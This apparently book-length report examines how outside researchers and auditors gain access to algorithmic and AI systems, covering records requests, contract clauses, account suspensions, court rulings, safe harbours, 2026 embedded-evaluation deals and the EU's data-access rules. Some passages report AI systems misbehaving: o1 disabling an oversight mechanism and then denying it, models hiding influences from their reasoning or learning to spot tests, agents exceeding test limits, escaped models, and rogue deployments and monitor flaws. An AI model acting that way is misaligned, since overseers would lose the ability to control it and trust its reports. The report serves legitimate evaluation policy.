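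If the customer is a public body, researchers can request its records under freedom-of-information law, as IPVM did with Evolv's customers. For *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, used a public-records request to obtain risk scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The scores came from COMPAS, a program Northpointe sold to courts to predict reoffending. ProPublica checked the scores of more than 7,000 people against records of later arrests. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants.

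Northpointe replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for Black and white defendants. Both findings can be true because the two groups had different overall rates of rearrest, so much of the dispute was about which measure of fairness matters. ProPublica could argue this publicly because it had the scores and the outcomes, though it never saw the program's formula. Public records requests can take months, and officials may black out whatever a vendor calls a trade secret. Private customers usually have no duty to answer such requests.

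### Benchmark clauses

A vendor can try to stop these studies through its contracts. The best-known example is the benchmark clause, which dates from a dispute about databases. In 1982 David DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, began measuring the speed of competing database programs (Dyck, 2002, *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*). Oracle's program performed poorly, which displeased its chief executive, Larry Ellison, and the company then added a licence term forbidding anyone to publish benchmarks of its databases without its approval.

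Most database vendors later copied Oracle's clause, according to the data software company Databricks (2021). It blames these clauses for the many published comparisons that leave the products unnamed. Such comparisons may help researchers, but they are nearly useless to a buyer who wants to know which database is faster.

Databricks dropped its DeWitt clause in 2021, and its rival Snowflake soon made a similar change. SingleStore, another database company, announced the same decision in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking*. All three companies had a commercial reason to welcome comparisons they expected to win. Dicken reports in *Transparency in benchmarking* that many cloud vendors still restrict comparative tests.

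Small Datum (2020), a database engineer's blog, quotes a term from Amazon's cloud division under which customers who test its services agree that Amazon may test theirs in return, "irrespective of any restrictions on Benchmarks" in their own terms. This seems fairer than a ban, and it pressures competitors to drop their restrictions on testing. A university usually has no competing product, so it gives up nothing by agreeing.

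American law gives researchers some protection from benchmark clauses. In 2003 a New York court ordered Network Associates, an antivirus company, to stop using terms that forbade customers to publish reviews or test results without its consent. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments of what they bought. A hospital that has negotiated its own contract with a vendor probably can't rely on the act, because it protects only individuals with standard-form contracts.

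### Terms for AI products

AI developers' terms of service often restrict which tests people may run rather than whether they may publish the results. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that popular AI systems' terms prohibited many common methods of finding safety flaws, such as getting past a model's safeguards. The terms therefore interfered most with important safety tests. Someone measuring how easily a chatbot gives instructions for a crime risked losing their account, though they would probably have had no trouble testing its algebra.

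Some terms of service included open threats. In December 2023 Midjourney, the company behind the image generator of the same name, warned customers that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues interpret this clause as also deterring researchers, because testing whether a program copies protected images requires getting it to produce some.

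Vendors also commonly forbid reverse engineering, which means working out how a product operates from the outside. A broad ban could cover ordinary research, such as sending a model thousands of inputs to see what changes its answers. Under European Union law, a contract cannot stop someone who is entitled to use a copy of a program from observing, studying and testing how it functions. It is less clear how far this protects research on an online service, because the user never receives a copy.

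### Suspended accounts

A vendor can stop a study by closing the researcher's account, without having to win a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Among these, Midjourney suspended the most. An artist investigating whether Midjourney copied protected images repeatedly lost access without warning or explanation. The artist got no refunds and soon spent hundreds of dollars on new accounts, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

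These reports came from the authors and their colleagues, and the paper acknowledges that the sample leaves out researchers already deterred by the risks. The sample therefore can't show how common suspensions are. The paper also describes a plausible further effect, that researchers choose safer subjects to keep accounts they need for other work.

Facebook's dispute with the Ad Observatory shows that suspending researchers' accounts can disrupt more than the disputed project. Facebook told the researchers in October 2020 to stop collecting advertisements through their browser extension, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. This also cut off their access to Facebook's own research tools, which they were using for other work. Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) privacy order required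 it to act. The researchers answered that these people were advertisers, whose advertisements were already public. An FTC official then wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research. The privacy concern was legitimate, but Facebook could have asked for an independent inspection of the extension instead of disabling the accounts.

### What American courts have decided

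The law researchers have feared most is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law from 1986. It penalises people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have, and companies can also sue under it. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorised access, a researcher could commit a crime by signing up under a false name.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination using fake job seekers and fake job offers asked a federal court whether this would be a crime. The court concluded that breaking a website's terms of service was not by itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced a risk of prosecution. The ruling's reasoning applies well to research on AI products, but it came from a trial court and doesn't bind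 other judges.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are entitled to see. By this reasoning, a paying customer who asks a chatbot forbidden questions seems closer to Van Buren than to someone who enters an off-limits part of a computer. However, the court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits, or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password. A researcher who gets around a block after a suspension is therefore in a weaker legal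 position than one who only breaks the terms of service.

Neither ruling prevents a company from suing for breach of contract. X, formerly Twitter, brought such a suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published critical reports on hate speech on the site. X accused CCDH of scraping, or automatically collecting, posts in violation of the terms, and sought tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising revenue. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed *X Corp. v. CCDH*, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X's losses came from advertisers' reactions to the reports, not from any damage the scraping did to its computers. X appealed.

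Breyer's reasoning would help an evaluator who had harmed the company only by publishing a damaging result. It would help less if the tests themselves had caused a measurable loss, for instance by overloading a service. Even a lawsuit that fails can deter people, because the defendant still has to hire lawyers. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear of being sued.

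Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a vendor might claim that its safeguards are such measures. Researchers petitioned the US Copyright Office for an exemption covering studies of bias in generative AI. The government declined in October 2024, largely because the office thought most of the obstacles the researchers described came from vendors' terms and account closures rather than from Section 1201.

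### The safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from some of these risks. Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to offer two kinds voluntarily. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules, and to treat their work as authorised under the anti-hacking law. A technical safe harbour is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and to give them a fair appeal if they are suspended.

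In return, researchers would test only the systems the rules cover, report flaws promptly and avoid harming users. They would keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, as with flaws in ordinary software. If they came across other people's confidential data, they would stop testing, report it at once and delete their copies.

A criminal caught asking for help with a weapon could falsely claim to be a researcher testing the safeguards. Longpre and colleagues reply to this objection that the protection would depend on what people did, so calling oneself a researcher would not be enough. Someone who used the answers to cause harm, or who never reported the flaw, would have broken the rules and could still be sued or prosecuted.

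This reply works well for the legal promise, because a court can examine the evidence afterwards. It works less well for the technical promise, because the vendor has to decide whether to block an account while requests are still coming in, and a later investigation can't undo the release of dangerous instructions. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for what they do. This would make it harder for criminals to get access, but it would also make it harder for unknown researchers without a university, and a vendor might choose only partners who rarely criticise it. The alternative is to let the vendor suspend accounts freely but have an independent party review appeals. This is easier to introduce, but an appeal that takes two months can still ruin a three-month study.

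A follow-up with many of the same authors, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), moves from protecting researchers to handling what they find. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programs at AI companies that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a shared centre that passes reports to every affected company. The shared centre is valuable because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others, and a researcher who reports it to only one company leaves the rest exposed.

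Some vendors have made part of the legal promise. By March 2024 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had programs that rewarded people for reporting security flaws, and some offered a safe harbour with them. Most of this protection covered conventional problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, but not tests of what a model would say or do. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Anthropic and Meta claimed "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Those terms give little protection to a researcher with unfavourable findings, since the company can withdraw its promise after reading them.

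In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. Before relying on any safe harbor, a researcher should check whether it covers the model's behavior and who decides what counts as good faith.

### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

Even security researchers, who have had decades to develop rules for this work, disagree about what those rules allow. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that its AI agents had exploited weaknesses in business software that Anthropic uses (Tangermann, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, 2026). Anthropic said that Cathedral had broken the rules of Anthropic's program for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said that it had followed research standards (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents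 Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, 2026).

Both statements could be true, because a company's rules can be stricter than the customs of the profession. But Longpre and colleagues propose protecting only researchers who follow the company's published rules, so Cathedral would have no claim to protection if Anthropic is right about the breach. The case for Cathedral's approach is that real attackers ignore such rules, and a company can write them to exclude its weakest systems from testing. However, the software in this dispute belonged to a third company, so Anthropic could not have given permission to attack it.

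## Access granted by agreement with the company

A vendor that agrees to a study removes most of the legal risk and can grant access that outsiders could not get on their own. This access ranges roughly upward from free accounts on the ordinary product to early versions, versions without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, its internals, and finally the company's documents and staff.

The best-known argument for giving auditors more than black-box access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues. They observed that auditors of the most advanced systems had mostly had only black-box access. They argued that white-box access lets auditors run stronger attacks on a model and interpret it better. They also added a category called "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the company built and deployed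 the system, such as its code, training data and internal test results.

Companies can give evaluators a higher level of access without giving them the more basic levels. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI hosted METR and Redwood staff who could not query the model they were investigating.

### Accounts, early versions and unfiltered models

A vendor of reading software might give a university 500 free pupil accounts, and an AI developer might give it API credits. Neither shows the evaluator anything that a paying customer can't see, but both make larger studies affordable. In 2024 OpenAI's programme for researchers offered up to $1,000 in credits. That buys 50,000 chatbot answers at two cents each, which is plenty for most studies, but only 200 agent runs at $5 each. If the agent misbehaves in 5% of those runs, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the evaluator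 could hardly tell a model with a 3% rate of misbehaviour from one with a 7% rate. *External Researcher Access to Closed Foundation Models* (2024), a report that Mozilla commissioned, found the researcher programmes at the time too limited for independent scrutiny.

An evaluator who gets a model before its release can warn the company while there is still time to change the model. In the Future of Life Institute's (2025) survey of AI developers' safety practices, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved partway through training) as well as the final candidates for release.

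Checkpoints saved during training can reveal problems that tests of the finished model miss. Suppose a model lies about its work in 12% of test cases halfway through training and in 0.5% at the end. An evaluator who sees only the final version records 0.5% and has no reason to look further. With access to both versions, the evaluator would want to know why the rate fell, since training may have made the model more honest or may have taught it to recognise tests.

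Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The argument still seems right, since a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from a model already in use inside the company.

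If a released chatbot refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests, the evaluator learns that its safeguards usually work, but learns very little about what someone could get by defeating them. Testers who want to measure the model's underlying ability therefore ask for a version with its safeguards lowered, as AISI did for its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. The results of such tests are a poor guide to how the public product behaves.

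OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the test's intended boundaries. It blamed the incidents on the test configurations and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities. A company that hands over an unfiltered model can therefore reasonably ask where the evaluator will run it.

### Reasoning traces and internals

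Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. Companies often show users only a summary of it, but the raw text can help an evaluator tell whether a model made a mistake or acted deliberately. When Apollo tested o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, it saw o1 disable an oversight mechanism and then deny having done so. Apollo had no access to the reasoning, so it asked o1 to summarise its own. OpenAI conceded that nobody could be sure these summaries were faithful. By early 2026, however, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each let METR read the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

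Even a model's raw reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases.

White-box access lets an evaluator check the model more directly, in at least three ways:

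- The evaluator can calculate which small change to an input would most increase the chance of a bad output, make the change, and repeat. Someone with black-box access has to find such inputs largely by trial and error.
- The evaluator can retrain the model slightly to see whether a dangerous ability survives beneath its refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents.
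- The evaluator can measure activity inside the model and look for patterns that accompany deception or error.

White-box access would also help with ordinary products. A hospital's scan-reading program may score well because it has learned to recognise the label that one clinic prints in the corner of its images. An evaluator with access to the program's internals can see which part of the image drove the result, while a black-box evaluator might never think to test the program with the label covered.

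Vendors worry most about theft when auditors have access to a model's internals. Casper and colleagues reply that a company can provide this access without handing over a copy, for example through a custom interface or on its own premises, under a contract that penalises leaks.

### Documents and staff

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before Anthropic released the model, working mainly through an API. Mythos 5 solved so many that METR could not estimate an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

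Internal documents can fill some of this gap and let an outsider check the company's reasoning. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, citing a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using non-public materials and found the evidence inadequate because the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

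If only 20 employees answer such a survey and all of them say "no", the result is still compatible with about 14% of all employees thinking "yes". METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Querying Opus 4.6 could not have revealed the miscounted answer.

Interviews with employees can reveal things that nobody wrote down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews are valuable because employees "help you find your blind spots". For example, an engineer may mention in passing that the company ran a test twice and put only the second result in the report.

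Because access comes in many combinations, some writers prefer to grade the assurance an audit provides. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes four "AI Assurance Levels" that Brundage and colleagues defined in the founding framework of AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

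### The promises of September 2026

Until 2026, companies mostly invited outsiders to test a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader arrangement in which every leading AI company would give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan regardless of what its competitors did. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on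 12 September.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company could keep it by hiring an outside firm for a narrow test. The difference mattered in November, when OpenAI presented its new pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz found this plausible, but noticed that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's pledge and took this as a sign that it was retreating from that pledge.

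### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic announced its first agreement, with Accenture, on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing whether they behave as intended, and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training and speak directly to employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

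Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably meets them. Even if Accenture received Anthropic's entire $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. Faculty is far smaller, and the evaluators' own jobs may depend on the contract. Accenture has another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a business partnership under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and sell services built on it.

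METR's team started in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. 春夏冬 (2026) explains in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. This arrangement comes closest to what the two chief executives promised. Apart from the access and tokens that companies provide, METR is funded by donations.

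Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Hugging Face would be an unusual evaluator because it was the victim of an AI company's escaped models.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, will help monitor and debug training.

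The agreements differ considerably in how much they open:

| Agreement | Duration and team | What the company opens | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Investment planned over five years | Models, including during training, and staff | No settled rules on reporting at the start |
| Anthropic and METR | Six people, from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, almost on a par with Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic may redact non-public information |
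| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some staff | OpenAI may redact confidential information and pre-approves staff contacts |
| OpenAI and METR | First phase of two planned assessments | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from one training run | First phase covers that run only |
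| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected internal tests, transcripts, safety documents | No published results on unreleased models, and OpenAI may request redactions |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Researchers embedded for a continuing collaboration | Model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

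Goodfire fits the definition of a third-party evaluator least well. It will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but evaluating a client that recently tried to buy it puts Goodfire in an awkward position.

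Transluce has described its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such vetting is reasonable for people who will handle secret models, but OpenAI could interpret "conflicts of interest" broadly enough to exclude a known critic. Publishing the number of people rejected, with the reasons, would make such an exclusion harder.

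Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and, if that doesn't settle them, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of the executives but is part of the organisation under study.

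The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter more than any redaction. Suppose Transluce found that a released model deceived its testers in 1% of cases and an unreleased one in 8%. The public would see only the 1% figure. The board's committee would see both, because it gets the complete report, and it could make the company act, but outsiders could not tell whether it had. OpenAI's staff may already be using the unreleased models for sensitive work.

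OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its details. The second study could address many of the pilot's limitations. Until the two sides agree on it, though, Transluce could lose that study by publishing a harsh report, which is the problem Bak-Coleman raised about the hope of future access.

### The fight over publication

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. A month later, according to Reuters, both companies were seeking significant control in their negotiations with evaluators. Reuters cited unnamed people with knowledge of the discussions.

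The companies feared that embedded evaluators would leak secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This restriction seems fair for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would have forced METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and few groups have METR's experience. Observation is harder to defend, because employees are unlikely to volunteer worries about a product in front of a colleague representing management. OpenAI's November protocol addresses leaks partly through conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

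One of Reuters's sources pointed out that the information a company considers its most important secrets can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a company's rivals would want to know how much AI is speeding up its research, and so would anyone worried about AI systems building their own successors.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the removed information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

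Anthropic therefore kept Amodei's promise about key findings in a narrow sense. Readers know what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This loss is more serious because METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator with the same access could have read it differently. One remedy would be to let a second group see the unredacted evidence and state publicly whether it agrees.

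On paper, Apollo's terms put sensible limits on OpenAI's control over what is published. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may also explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". This protects readers from mistaking a partial study for a complete one, though it doesn't give them the missing evidence.

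### How far the access falls short of an employee's

When OpenAI announced the pilots, Von Arx complained to NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

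Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what it learns in these conversations only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement or Apollo has independent proof. The rule is reasonable because remarks in a corridor are often wrong, but it restricts Apollo more when Apollo has less access to OpenAI's systems. For example, if an engineer said that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could prove it with the logs. Without them, it would need OpenAI to confirm its own lapse. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited the report.

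OpenAI disputed the complaint that its programme was shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI added that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

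Both sides can be right about the facts, because the company may give deep access to a few sensitive systems while most of it stays closed. But the critics have the better case that this is not "employee-level" access. Transluce, which chose to take part, says outright that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Few employees can see everything either, and a limited pilot is a reasonable way to begin, but Altman had promised more.

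### What the access has yielded

METR's work in 2026 gives the best evidence so far of what evaluators can learn when companies cooperate. In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from mid-February to mid-March, METR studied "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard to stop. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have reached this conclusion, because it required access to unreleased models and information about how each company monitored them.

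In October METR found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it. Some campaigners and politicians responded to METR's November findings by calling for new regulation.

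These results count against the suspicion that companies give evaluators access only to be praised, but they don't show how many criticisms evaluators leave out. METR, which is unusually frank about such omissions, says that in the four-company pilot it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. METR attributes such choices partly to its need for good working relationships with the companies, but it stands by its conclusions.

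Access alone also doesn't show that an evaluation was sound. Evaluators could spend a year inside a company and run only weak tests, or good tests that nobody can repeat. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of METR's arrangement with Anthropic that the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter alongside access. A buyer or regulator who hears that a product has had an "embedded evaluation" should ask what the evaluators tested, what they found, and what they asked for and didn't get.

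Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that even a good team could do the job Amodei described, and argues that METR has too few staff and that they are too close to Anthropic's. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. METR has still published disagreements with Anthropic, which partly answers the concern about close ties.

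They don't answer his other objection, which is about power. The four companies in METR's pilot could withdraw at any time before approving the use of their non-public information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal. Readers of the report therefore can't know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew because it disliked the findings. METR gave the companies no right to approve the final report, which improved on some of its earlier agreements, but a company that feared the result could still have withdrawn before METR wrote the report. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't expel its supervisors after a critical report.

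## Access required by law or by customers

A company that gives an evaluator access voluntarily can also withdraw it. Laws and purchase contracts can make access mandatory. In 2023 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) reports that commenters named lack of access to AI systems as one of the chief barriers to accountability, and it describes a role for government in providing access. Existing rules differ most in who gets access. Some give it to a regulator, some to an auditor the company hires, and only a few to researchers who choose their own questions.

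### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 European Union law, covers online platforms and search engines, including their ranking and recommendation algorithms. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess the risks they pose to society, pay for a yearly outside audit, and give researchers data. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The audits and risk assessments are public, but Scott and Jahangir (2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*) found them so long and legalistic that they built an AI search tool to help people read them.

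Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data. For data that are already public, such as posts, they apply directly to the platform. For internal data, they need approval from a national regulator, which then requires the platform to share the data. The second procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in the country where the platform is established or to the one in their own country.
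2. The regulator in the platform's country decides whether they qualify. For most large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. A regulator in the researchers' own country can only give an opinion.
3. If they qualify, the regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request", which sets the dates and the conditions of access.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes.
5. The regulator has another 15 days to rule on them. A platform that disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator doesn't have to take part.

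Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions for applicants. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, ask only for data they need, study systemic risks in the EU, and publish their results free of charge. Applicants don't have to live in the EU. A university team can meet these conditions, but a company that sells evaluations, such as Gray Swan, probably can't. Requiring applicants to study systemic risks also excludes a lot of useful research. Someone who wanted to know whether an app teaches algebra well would have no right to the data, even if the app had 45 million users.

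The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the details. Its examples of data that researchers may request include what individual users saw, how the platform personalised their recommendations, and the results of experiments on new features before launch. The experimental results are especially valuable because a platform can run experiments on millions of users that no outsider could repeat. However, neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by reading the word narrowly to mean ready-made sets of anonymous totals. The right also covers access to data, not testing, so it is doubtful whether a researcher could use it to query an unreleased model.

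A platform can object only if it does not have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations are not an automatic reason to refuse, but they can justify stricter conditions, such as a secure environment that the data never leave. This approach is sensible because it protects trade secrets without letting the platform block the study.

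### What researchers have got from it

The procedure is slow. The European Commission (2025) gave regulators 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide on an application, and they can extend this deadline. Two rounds of 15 days bring the total to about 20 weeks. If the platform asks for mediation, another five weeks can pass before the mediator starts. If a product changes every month, users would therefore no longer have the version the researcher asked to study.

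AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, applied on 17 February 2024, the day the rule was supposed to take effect, and waited 20 months for the procedure to open. In October 2025 it applied again, this time about Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many only read the summary. Google has these figures, which outsiders can only estimate.

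The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. The next day, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained any data, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). Regulators still had not approved any application by 16 September, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), notes published that day on a conference speech by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German research institute.

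A request for platform data can fail before it reaches the company. Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague wanted TikTok's data on paid political content during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened, but the Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions, so TikTok never had to object. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) admit in *If at first you don't succeed* that they could not even prove they worked for universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had prepared the request like a grant application, although it was a legal procedure. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start, which favours large universities.

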